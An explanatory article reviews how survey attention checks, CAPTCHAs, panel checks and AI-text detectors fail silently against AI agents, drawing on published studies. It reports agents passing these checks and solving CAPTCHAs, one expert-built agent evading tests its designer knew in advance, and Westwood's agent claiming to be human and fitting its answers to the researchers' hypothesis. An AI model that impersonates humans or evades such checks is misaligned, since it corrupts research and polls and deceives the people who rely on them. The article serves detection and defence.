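# Safeguards Built Around Human Limits and How They Fail Silently Against AI Agents

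## How screens rely on human limits, and what silent failure means

A screen is a test that an institution uses to decide whom or what to let through. Survey companies screen respondents, banks screen account applicants, universities screen essays and exam scripts, and employers screen job applications. An institution may run a screen many thousands of times, so it keeps the test cheap by measuring a proxy for what it cares about. A survey company cannot watch respondents think, so it includes a question with one obvious answer and checks their responses. A university cannot watch students write their essays, so it compares the finished text with a database of older texts.

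A screen uses something easy to observe (a correct answer, original text, a face that matches a passport photo) as evidence of something harder to check (an attentive person, the student's own work, a real customer). The inference usually depends on a human limit, meaning a weakness or constraint common to people, such as wandering attention or slow writing. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give everyday examples of checks built around such limits. Casinos rotate their dealers because a dealer who does the same task for too long makes mistakes, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none stays inside a patient. These checks work because human error follows a familiar pattern, rising and falling with fatigue and distraction. An AI agent, meaning an AI system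 that carries out a task over many steps, such as by operating a web browser, does not tire by the fortieth question. It can pass a test for tiredness, so the examiner can't tell from a pass who or what took the test.

An attention check is a question planted in a survey to detect careless responding, which *More than just noise* defines as failing to read an item or to process its content adequately. *Instructional manipulation checks* (2009) presented one version as a tool for finding participants who do not follow instructions. Researchers inferred carelessness from a wrong answer. Someone who agrees that "All my friends are aliens", an example in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, has probably not read the sentence. This inference is imperfect, since some people give the unexpected answer even after reading the item aloud. Inferring attentiveness from a right answer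 also relies on an unexamined assumption that the respondent is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, calls this the field's foundational assumption and rejects it, having built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials.

### When a test tells people apart

Economists worked out the general condition for such a test long before AI could take one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring and sees only the applicant's attributes. Spence uses "indices" for attributes an applicant cannot alter, such as age, and "signals" for those an applicant can acquire at a cost, such as education. A signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the less productive ones more to acquire.

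In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't acquire the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive workers do if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. If a new tool cut the first group's cost to 1/10 per unit, its members would earn 2 − y\*/10 after costs, which exceeds 1 at every threshold in that range. Everyone would then acquire the education, and the employer could no longer tell the groups apart.

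*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a model of the market for academic research assistants, describes the same collapse using a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable it is that an able, hard-working assistant produces polished work than that a less able one who makes little effort does. As AI takes over routine tasks, the ratio for those tasks approaches one. At one, polished work provides no information about the assistant's ability or effort.

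A signal that people can buy can still be informative, though. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own, without employers being able to tell. As long as workers cannot also sell such output, there is an equilibrium in which employers still learn each worker's ability, because purchases by weaker workers raise the amount that stronger ones must produce to stand apart. This only works if stronger workers can keep producing more of the signal. An attention check has one right answer and an identity check ends in a match or no match, so an honest person cannot outdo an agent on either.

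The common screens lean on quite different limits:

| Screen | What it observes | What its owner concludes | Human limit behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check in a survey | The expected answer to a planted item | An attentive person is answering | People tire, skim and lose focus |
| CAPTCHA | A solved puzzle | A person is at the keyboard | None: it relies on a limit of machines |
| Remote proctoring | A candidate alone on camera, with no suspicious movement | The candidate worked unaided | People must look away, speak or reach for something to get help |
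| Online coursework | Completed assignments | The student did the work and learned from it | Doing the work takes hours, and a human stand-in is costly |
| Plagiarism check | Text that matches no stored source | The student wrote it | Writing is slow, so people who cheat tend to copy |
| AI-text detector | Wording with few traces typical of AI | A person wrote it | None: it relies on regularities in machine text |
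| Identity check | A live face that matches a document | The real customer is present | People cannot change their face |
| Video interview | Fluent answers in real time | The candidate has the knowledge | People cannot research and compose an answer in seconds |
| Application or submission filtered by effort | A long or tailored piece of writing | The sender is serious | Writing takes time, so few people send many |

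In Spence's terms, a face is an index, meaning a trait an applicant can't change. Software that can generate a convincing live face turns it into a signal, which an applicant can buy.

CAPTCHAs are the clearest exception to the pattern. *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined the test as one that humans can pass and current computer programs cannot, so it stops being valid once programs can pass it. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a growing class of problems that are easy for AI but too hard for humans within a tight time limit. A website that wants to admit people cannot use those problems. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) concludes that existing CAPTCHAs fail to distinguish a human user from an agent that can reason through a sequence of steps.

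### Agents, AI-assisted people and scripted bots

Automated survey respondents existed before language models. Scripted bots follow rules written in advance and cope badly with anything the rules do not cover. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* recounts that bots could easily tick boxes and rating scales, so researchers asked respondents to justify an answer in their own words, expecting this to expose the bots. *Effective Recruitment or Bot Attack?* contrasts scripted bots with those that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and can therefore interpret a question and answer it coherently. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports a researcher's finding that what looked like a bot was often a person in another country, with little English, who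 was filling in surveys for money.

An AI-assisted person does the task themselves but uses AI for part of it, such as translating a question or polishing a paragraph. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, call this "Partial LLM Mediation" and call handing the whole study to an agent "Full LLM Delegation". They place the two on a continuum with no clear cutoffs. In their pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. This is process evidence, a record of how someone did a task rather than what they answered. It fits both a person who wanted help with one sentence and a person who delegated everything, which makes a sharp line hard to draw.

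The distinction between AI-assisted people and AI agents still matters because the two undermine different inferences. A CAPTCHA works correctly when it admits an AI-assisted person, since that person is human. Both are a problem for a health survey that measures what people know, because such a survey assumes that answers reflect the respondent's own knowledge, as Aung (2026) points out in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*. The two also differ in scale. A person with a chatbot still has to sit through each survey, whereas *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (Anders, Buder and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "inexpensive, untiring, and easily scaled". The paper treats mass impersonation by custom-built agents as a speculative scenario, the most severe of three levels that begin with ordinary human use of AI for help.

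### Measuring a screen

A few rates describe how well a screen works, and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives real values for most of them. The team gave a survey with 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. They then kept the five tests that best separated the known people from the known agents.

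The pass rate is the share of a group, human or agent, that a screen lets through. The detection rate is the share of agent submissions it catches, so for a pass-or-fail screen it equals 100% minus the agents' pass rate. The five tests together caught every commercial agent that worked alone. They caught 67% of runs by ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, when a person helped it, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. A detection rate is therefore specific to the kind of agent and how it is used.

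The false positive rate is the share of genuine human submissions that a screen wrongly flags. It was 2.4% among the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person. Whether a flag is wrong depends on what the owner is using the screen to detect. A careless person who fails an attention check is correctly flagged if the owner is looking for carelessness, but is a false positive if the owner takes the failure as a sign of AI.

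Prevalence is the true share of submissions that come from agents. Owners rarely know it. They see the flag rate instead, which is the share of submissions that the screen flags, rightly or wrongly. Zhang and colleagues found flag rates from 6% to 41% across the seven platforms, and they caution that people who look up answers or paste text may account for some of the flags.

Some detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often grade these by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen agent submission higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many agents at a cutoff that keeps false accusations rare.

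### What gets through

The owner of a screen mostly cares about the entries that pass. Write p for prevalence, a for the agents' pass rate and h for the humans' pass rate. Agents who pass make up p·a of all submissions and humans who pass make up (1−p)·h, so:

**share of agents among those who pass = p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·h)**

The table uses an invented survey with 10,000 entries, 10% of them from agents, and an attention check that 90% of people pass. It compares an agent that nearly always fails the check with one that nearly always passes.

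| | Agents pass 5% of the time | Agents pass 99.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Agents accepted | 50 | 998 |
| Agents' share of accepted entries | 0.6% | 11% |
| Entries rejected | 1,850 (18.5%) | 902 (9%) |
| Agents among the rejected | 950 | 2 |

Before screening, agents make up 10% of entries. The check cuts their share of accepted entries to 0.6% with the weaker agent, but raises it to 11% with the stronger one, because it rejects a tenth of the people and almost none of the agents. Screening multiplies the odds that an entry comes from an agent by a/h, the agents' pass rate divided by people's. It therefore reduces the agents' share only if agents pass less often than people do, and leaves it unchanged if the two rates are equal.

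The example's invented values are within the range of published ones. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, roughly 80% of human participants passed all four attention checks and between 96% and 99% passed the clearest one. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*, 13% of 1,946 respondents failed a standard check. The prevalence of agents is much less certain. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, a survey company, funded the study and built its detection tool. Uncertainty about prevalence matters most once a check has stopped working. At a prevalence of 40%, agents would make up 3.6% of accepted entries if they passed the example's check 5% of the time, and 42.5% if they passed 99.8%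 of the time.

### Silent and visible failure

The rejection rate in the example falls by about half, from 18.5% to 9%. An owner who has always read a rejection as a careless respondent will conclude that respondents have become more careful. This is a silent failure, in which the screen stops separating those it should while the figures its owner watches look normal or better. The check still removes the 900 people who fail it, just as before. Spence's employer would eventually find out, because a worker's output on the job corrects mistaken beliefs about what a degree means, but a survey researcher has no later observation of a respondent to correct the mistake.

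Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a similar real case, a 2024 field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers. Those answers scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers, so an exam board looking at its averages would have seen a slightly better cohort.

A screen fails visibly when its owner notices that it has stopped working, for example because of a flood of submissions or complaints. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking new stories in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) explains that the effort of writing a story had previously kept submissions to a number the editors could read. The magazine later reopened, saying that it could separate human stories from AI-written ones adequately. A mistake in that sorting would be far harder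 to notice than the flood was, because an AI-written story that gets through looks to the editors like any other story they accept.

Engineers have long drawn a similar distinction, though their terms vary. Avižienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish signaled failures, which set off a warning, from unsignaled ones, which do not. They use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers no output at all. Recent usage is closer to the sense that matters for screens. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, sort faults in the software that routes requests to AI models into "loud" and "silent", where a silent fault reports success and passes every standard health check while corrupting the content. They catalogue only five faults, two of them silent. They discovered one of those two, a bug that deleted parts of conversations, only because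 they happened to be measuring conversation quality as well as server health.

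## Attention checks in online surveys

The most common kind of attention check tells respondents which answer to select, such as "strongly agree". *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* also describes "speed bump" questions, which require a moment's reasoning. In one, respondents read that "the man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and must say who was weak. Researchers use speed bumps against both hasty people and bots, assuming that a simple script cannot work out whom "he" refers to.

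Impossible-claim questions detect a different habit, which is saying yes to everything. They ask whether the respondent has done something that nobody has, such as eating at a fictional restaurant. Some paid respondents say yes automatically because a yes may qualify them for more surveys. This can badly distort estimates of rare behaviour, since a handful of automatic yeses may outnumber the true ones. The Association for Psychological Science cites a 2020 online study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Researchers who tried to replicate the study found serious problems with data quality.

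A "reverse shibboleth" is a task that is easy for AI but that almost no human respondent can do, such as writing a program in the old programming language FORTRAN. A correct answer therefore suggests that the respondent is an AI. The check only catches agents that do the task, because an agent that replies "I don't know" looks the same as a person who can't do it.

### What agents can pass

Westwood took 20 attention checks from four published papers and gave each one to his agent 300 times. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials and passed 18 of the 20 checks every time. It did about as well on the other two types of question.

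| Type of question | Whom it should catch | Result for Westwood's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check (20 items) | People who do not read the question | Passed 99.8% of trials |
| Impossible claim (6 items) | People who say yes to everything | Made no impossible claims |
| Reverse shibboleth (6 tasks) | AI that shows more than human ability | Declined 97.7% of the tasks |

The agent declined every request to write FORTRAN or recite the US Constitution. It attempted a calculus problem most often, but even that task would have exposed it as an AI in fewer than one trial in eight.

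To save time, Westwood generated these figures without having the agent operate a survey page, so they do not measure whether its typing or pointer movements would look human. He also had no sample of real people to compare it with, which Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey company Prolific, considers the study's most basic flaw. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon also points out that the agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, far more than most people could. Westwood had noted this giveaway himself. He claims only that the agent is plausible enough to pass the filters researchers now use, and the attention-check results support that.

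AI agents can pass attention checks without using a leading model. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a mock survey 600 times, using three small models that anyone can download. The agents did not always finish the survey, but all three models passed the attention checks on both its text page and its image page in 100% of runs. The team built the survey for the experiment, so the result shows only that the agents can pass these checks when no survey company stands between them and the questions.

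Other tests still separate agents from people. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests on both groups, and neither the attention check nor the impossible-claim question was among the five most effective. The best test looked for typing with an unnaturally fast or even rhythm, too few keystrokes, or patterns of pasting that people do not produce. It caught every commercial agent that worked alone and flagged none of the 211 people who took the survey in person. The second best was a reverse shibboleth in several parts, so that format still has some value against off-the-shelf agents. Zhang's team stresses that its effective tests look for things AI does differently from people, without assuming that AI is worse at anything.

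The team also invited outside experts to design agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the tests were. A seventh designer knew every test in advance, and the resulting agent passed all four that the designer tried to beat. But it took 22.5 minutes on average, against 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid participants $1. In a commentary on the study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) argue that this cost is what currently protects surveys from such agents, and that it offers little reassurance because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. They also see a problem with changing the tests often, because scientists need to share their methods, and operators of agents can learn from each published set of tests which behaviours to suppress.

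Agents sometimes refuse to complete surveys even when they are able to. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked three commercial browser agents to complete a survey about drones and privacy, in 270 runs in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times, after inferring from the consent form that the survey was meant to collect authentic human responses. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 of its 90 runs and Perplexity's agent completed 28. In 61 of those 63 completed surveys, the agent disclosed the use of AI when asked about it. Claude and Perplexity's agent were less likely to complete a version of the survey that asked respondents not to use AI. Claude refused it all 30 times, and Perplexity's agent completed it 7 times out of 30.

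Westwood's agent, by contrast, claimed to be human in every trial where he asked. Whether an agent discloses that it is an AI therefore depends partly on whoever deploys it. Xu and Malkin recommend asking respondents about AI use anyway, since the question takes almost no effort to include. It can catch people who use an ordinary agent casually, but it does little to stop someone who intends to deceive.

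### How a few false responses can change a result

Even a small number of agents could matter in a close contest. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few are needed because a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is only 16 respondents, and about that many extra responses for the trailing candidate would erase it. Reversing the lead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false responses.

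This calculation assumes that the agents are already in the poll. Westwood acknowledges that someone would first have to create accounts with a survey panel, a company's pool of registered respondents, and that the company would then have to select those accounts for the poll. If it selected members at random, agents would need to hold about 1% of the panel's accounts for 16 to appear in a sample of 1,600. Westwood thinks surveys that anyone can join are most at risk, and that polls that recruit from address lists or random telephone numbers are probably immune.

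In one of Westwood's simulations, adding fewer than 30 false responses to each of five polls in a series of ten makes a narrow lead in the polling average look like a tie. A pollster would have difficulty noticing the change because each altered poll stays within the normal range of sampling error.

Agents can also distort an experiment without anyone intending it. Westwood repeated a well-known study of whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. In an earlier replication with human participants, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% on a democracy, a gap of 9 points. The figures for his agent were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. The agent also correctly guessed the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, which suggests that it was fitting its answers to that hypothesis. The effect was much smaller, about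 3 points, in a second experiment on attitudes to welfare.

Careless people usually add random noise, which makes a real effect harder to find. AI agents whose answers lean towards the hypothesis make the effect look larger and clearer, and few researchers would question a clear result in the direction they expected. This silent failure is unusually harmful because the attention checks and the findings both look better than they should.

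Zhang and colleagues also found signs of distortion in real survey data. They asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who had failed an AI test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who had passed. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, removing the respondents who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which no longer differed significantly from the average among people who took the survey in person.

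### How common agents are

Westwood does not claim that agents dominate survey panels, and his experiments could not have shown it. Counting agents requires a test that works on real respondents, and the published counts conflict.

The largest of these studies, led by Gordon, is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint covering 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. The team used an automated check of each respondent's software environment and six behavioural measures. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Retraction Watch describes the 13 samples as 13 companies.

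In a validation test, the check had identified all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents (25 each) and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 125 AI-completed surveys, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.4% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to agents like the five tested.

Gordon does not think the check found many modern agents, even on MTurk. The responses it flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots his team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. He concludes that most of the flagged responses came from older, scripted bots. The comparison supports him, but it also shows a weakness in using data quality to look for agents, because any capable agent that escaped the check would have raised the average quality of the unflagged responses.

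Prolific funded the study, built the check, and employs Gordon and one of his co-authors. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because Prolific has not shared the check with outside researchers. Gordon has a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld part of his agent's code to prevent misuse, and has invited him to run the agent against Prolific's checks. Until somebody runs that test, the best evidence that agents can pass checks and the best evidence that they are rare both depend on tools the other side cannot examine.

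Zhang's team, which has published its data and materials, reports higher rates.

| Study | What it counts | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Signs of an automated respondent | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure on any of five AI tests | 41.0% | 6.0% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting that suggests AI use, or admitted use | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific only) |

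Much of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Gordon's check is designed to detect automation, while the tests in Zhang's study also flag some people, including some who paste in text or look up answers. The 6% flagged on Prolific may therefore include few agents or none. The 41% on MTurk is too high to explain in the same way, but MTurk is an outlier in all three studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

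Xu and Malkin were counting people who answered with help from AI. They recruited 250 participants in July and August 2025, before browser agents were widely available, and found no sign that any participant had used one. They mainly flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer into every open-ended question. The 8% on Prolific was 4 of 50 people, and the 83.7% on MTurk was 41 of 49. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, so these are rates of suspected AI use. In further Prolific samples of 50, they flagged 2% when the survey was twice as long and nobody when it asked people not to use AI, but the samples were too small to show that either change made a difference.

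Their results also show that a check that fails against agents can still work on AI-assisted people. Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of other participants, although the leading chatbots all got it right when Xu and Malkin tried them. These participants probably used AI to write their open-ended answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without much care. Their median time on the survey was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though that difference was not statistically significant. A screen that rejects only the quickest respondents would have missed many of them.

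Asking participants whether they used AI does not give a firmer figure. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using it, while in a 2024 survey that Westwood cites, 34.3% of Prolific respondents said they had used it for open-ended questions. Statistical patterns in the answers have also misled researchers. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might be present in one of their own Prolific datasets, based on response times and similar measures. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that these markers cannot establish that bots were present, but they still consider online studies vulnerable.

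Gordon and his co-authors regard the quality of human respondents as the more pressing problem. In their study, the type of platform affected data quality several times as much as agents or AI assistance did. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost of one respondent who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on panels that recruit and manage their own members, such as Prolific's, and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' respondents.

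Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, reached a similar view after tracing many apparent bots on MTurk to people abroad. According to the Association for Psychological Science, his team showed the account holders pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indian speakers call a brinjal. The problematic respondents gave the Indian name 96% of the time, and the team then confirmed the finding in video interviews. Litman and Gordon both work for companies that sell access to human respondents, but Westwood largely agrees with them on this point and thinks that people rushing through surveys for the money are probably still the most common source of fraud.

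### Checks on the panel instead of the answers

Most of the disagreement over Westwood's study is about how his agent would fare outside the experiment. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he showed an agent completing a survey that someone had given it. They consider this a much weaker finding than showing that an agent can join a panel, take part repeatedly and escape notice. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected their letter in May 2026, and they then released it themselves. Gordon is one of the five signatories, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.

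Panel-level checks examine an account over time. According to the letter, companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each member, verify the member's device, record behaviour across surveys and look for anomalies in the whole membership. Gordon adds that Prolific and similar companies allow one account per person, limit how many surveys each account receives, and permanently exclude anyone they catch. A cheat can now easily supply the one right answer an attention check requires, but passing panel-level checks means maintaining a believable account for months and risking its loss, which makes large-scale fraud much less profitable.

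The evidence that these checks work comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Gordon describes them as close to 100% effective, and CloudResearch reports that it detected every agent in its own tests and correctly identified more than 99% of people. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. They examined how the platforms with low failure rates enrol members and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

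Enrolment checks are less useful when a genuine member hands a survey over to an agent. *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a store manager who begins a survey after a long shift, reaches an open-ended question and turns on the agent in his browser to finish the rest. His identity, device and history are real. Westwood likewise argues that proposals to verify identity at the start of a survey do not guarantee that a human completes it. Catching the store manager requires a check that runs throughout the survey, such as the one Prolific introduced in February 2026, which monitors every question for non-human behaviour. Zhang's results for ChatGPT Atlas suggest that help from a person can make an agent harder to detect.

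Prolific backs its check with a guarantee. Bradley promises to refund researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent. This gives Prolific a financial reason to keep agents out, but it covers only agents that somebody detects. A low number of refunds could mean that there are few agents or that the check is missing them.

Westwood would have researchers demand more information before they buy a sample. He lists what a panel company should disclose:

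- how often it verifies its members' identities again after they join
- how many surveys it lets a member take in a day or a week
- how many surveys each respondent has completed in the past 1, 7 and 30 days
- how many attention checks each respondent has failed, and whether anyone has reported them for using AI
- whether each respondent's location matches their account, and whether they are using software that hides it

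He advises researchers to treat a company as high-risk if it cannot or will not answer. The list is practical because a well-run panel should already have the requested records, and researchers can compare answers from several companies.

Many surveys don't use a panel, and the researcher posts a link that anyone can follow. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists warning signs for such surveys, including batches of email addresses with the same format, similar IP addresses and many people who claim to belong to very small groups. These signs expose someone who carelessly submits many responses, but they would not expose a single agent that fills in the survey once.

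### Detecting agents from what they write

A researcher without panel records or keystroke data has only the answers to work with. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested how well AI use can be detected from them. Their benchmark, ASURRE, uses three real surveys from before 2020, when respondents could not have used a modern chatbot. They added three kinds of AI responses: human answers polished by a model, answers a model wrote from the question alone, and complete surveys filled in by agents that each imitated a particular respondent.

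Six existing detectors of AI-written text achieved AUROCs as high as 0.93 on answers written from the question alone. On polished answers, the better detectors scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Against agents that imitated a respondent, most scores fell between 0.50 and 0.65, and choosing the best detector for each setting gave an average of only 0.61. These detectors are designed for long passages, but a survey answer may be a few words.

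The agents were easier to recognise from their behaviour across a whole survey. In a survey about mental health in the technology industry, they typically answered 10 optional questions, compared with 2 for people. In a survey of PhD students, their answers varied in length about half as much as people's, and their shortest answer was typically 6 words long, compared with 2 for people. Their answers also stayed slightly closer to the wording of the question.

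Wang and colleagues combined these four cues into one score, using a few respondents known to be human as a reference. For each cue, let c be the respondent's value, m the median among the reference group, and d the group's typical distance from that median. The score is the largest of the four values of:

**s · (c − m) / d**

Here s is +1 if agents tend to have higher values on that cue and −1 if lower. Because the method takes the largest value across the four cues, it can still detect an agent that behaves like a person on three of them. With five reference respondents, it raised the average AUROC against the agents from 0.61 to 0.75.

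The new method is a clear improvement on existing detectors, but it misses most agents at any threshold a researcher could reasonably use. When Wang and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 27.7% of agent submissions, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. At 1%, it caught 15.5%, compared with 4.5%. In a survey with 900 people and 100 agents, the 5% threshold would flag 45 people and about 28 agents, so deleting every flagged response would remove more people than agents. On the shortest of the three surveys, the existing detectors caught more agents than the new method at both thresholds.

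For this detector, skipped optional questions and two-word answers are evidence that a respondent is human. This conflicts with the logic of attention checks, because researchers have traditionally treated such signs of low effort as a reason to distrust a respondent. A researcher who first removes everyone who seems careless will therefore discard some of the people who are easiest to tell apart from an agent.

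The method also needs several open-ended questions. When Wang and colleagues removed half of them, the average AUROC fell to 0.655, and a survey with only multiple-choice questions would give the method almost nothing to measure.

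## CAPTCHAs

Unlike an attention check, a CAPTCHA relies on a weakness of programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic. A website sets a task that is easy for a person but expensive to automate, which raises the cost of registering accounts or submitting forms at machine speed.

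### From puzzles to scores

According to *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*, from the United Nations University, the search engine AltaVista introduced the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from submitting spam links, and the spam fell by 95%. Early puzzles showed distorted letters. As text-recognition software improved, designers distorted the letters further, until people struggled to read them too. Google bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009 and moved to grids of photos, in which visitors might have to select every bus.

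Long before AI agents could solve CAPTCHAs, the person who solved one was not necessarily the visitor. Commercial services solve CAPTCHAs on behalf of programs, using a mixture of human workers and software. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven such services, which charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand puzzles, and cites an estimate that the market is worth $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. When a paid worker supplies the answer, the CAPTCHA correctly detects a human but still admits a program. Even at the highest price, an answer costs half a cent, so the puzzle deters only abuse that earns less than that per attempt.

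Many websites have since moved from puzzles to scores. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle and instead gives each session a score between 0 and 1, based on the visitor's behaviour and on signals from the browser and device. The website's operator decides how to handle low scores, and the default cutoff is 0.5. Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found one of the four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. Version 3 made up 67% of these deployments and version 2, which can still show a photo grid, made up 25%. The search missed sites that have a CAPTCHA only on an inner page, such as a sign-up form.

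Websites moved from puzzles to scoring largely because many customers give up when they meet a puzzle. The move also changed what is checked, from the visitor's answer to evidence of how the visitor behaves. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, CAPTCHA-solving services passed the puzzle-based checks every time but passed reCAPTCHA v3, which uses scoring, only 23% of the time on average. AI agents could get past both kinds of check under some conditions.

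Google has since made reCAPTCHA part of a wider product called Fraud Defense. The heise online article *Instead of picture puzzles* reports that the product also aims to detect AI agents, a category that a "human or bot" test did not include. Fraud Defense includes a QR-code challenge. Google Cloud, which sells the product, calls the challenge "AI-resistant" and says it should make automated fraud uneconomic.

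### What agents can solve

Researchers were slow to measure how well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) points out that earlier tests of web agents usually left out pages with CAPTCHAs because the agents could not get past them. A newer benchmark, *Humanity's Last Line of Verification* (HLL), tests CAPTCHA solving directly. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models ten families of puzzle, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in a set order. Each model worked as an agent, looking at the page, acting on it and looking again until it submitted an answer or ran out of time.

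The table gives average pass rates. The first two columns cover all ten families, and the last two cover the eight for which the team could also check the solving process.

| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Eight families, answer only | Eight families, answer and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
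| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer keeps out the leading models. Four of them read it correctly in every case and Grok 4 in 97.8% of cases. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time. Across the five puzzle families that had a harder version, Opus 4.6's average fell from 97.8% on the normal puzzles to 62.0% on the hard ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79.2% to 37.0%.

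The largest drop came when Song and colleagues also checked the process, counting a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags fit the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved. Opus 4.6 restored scrambled tiles correctly in 96.5% of cases, but none of its attempts passed the process check. On a puzzle that involves rearranging a board, its score barely changed, from 63.0% to 60.3%. A website that recorded only answers would have accepted almost all of the tile solutions.

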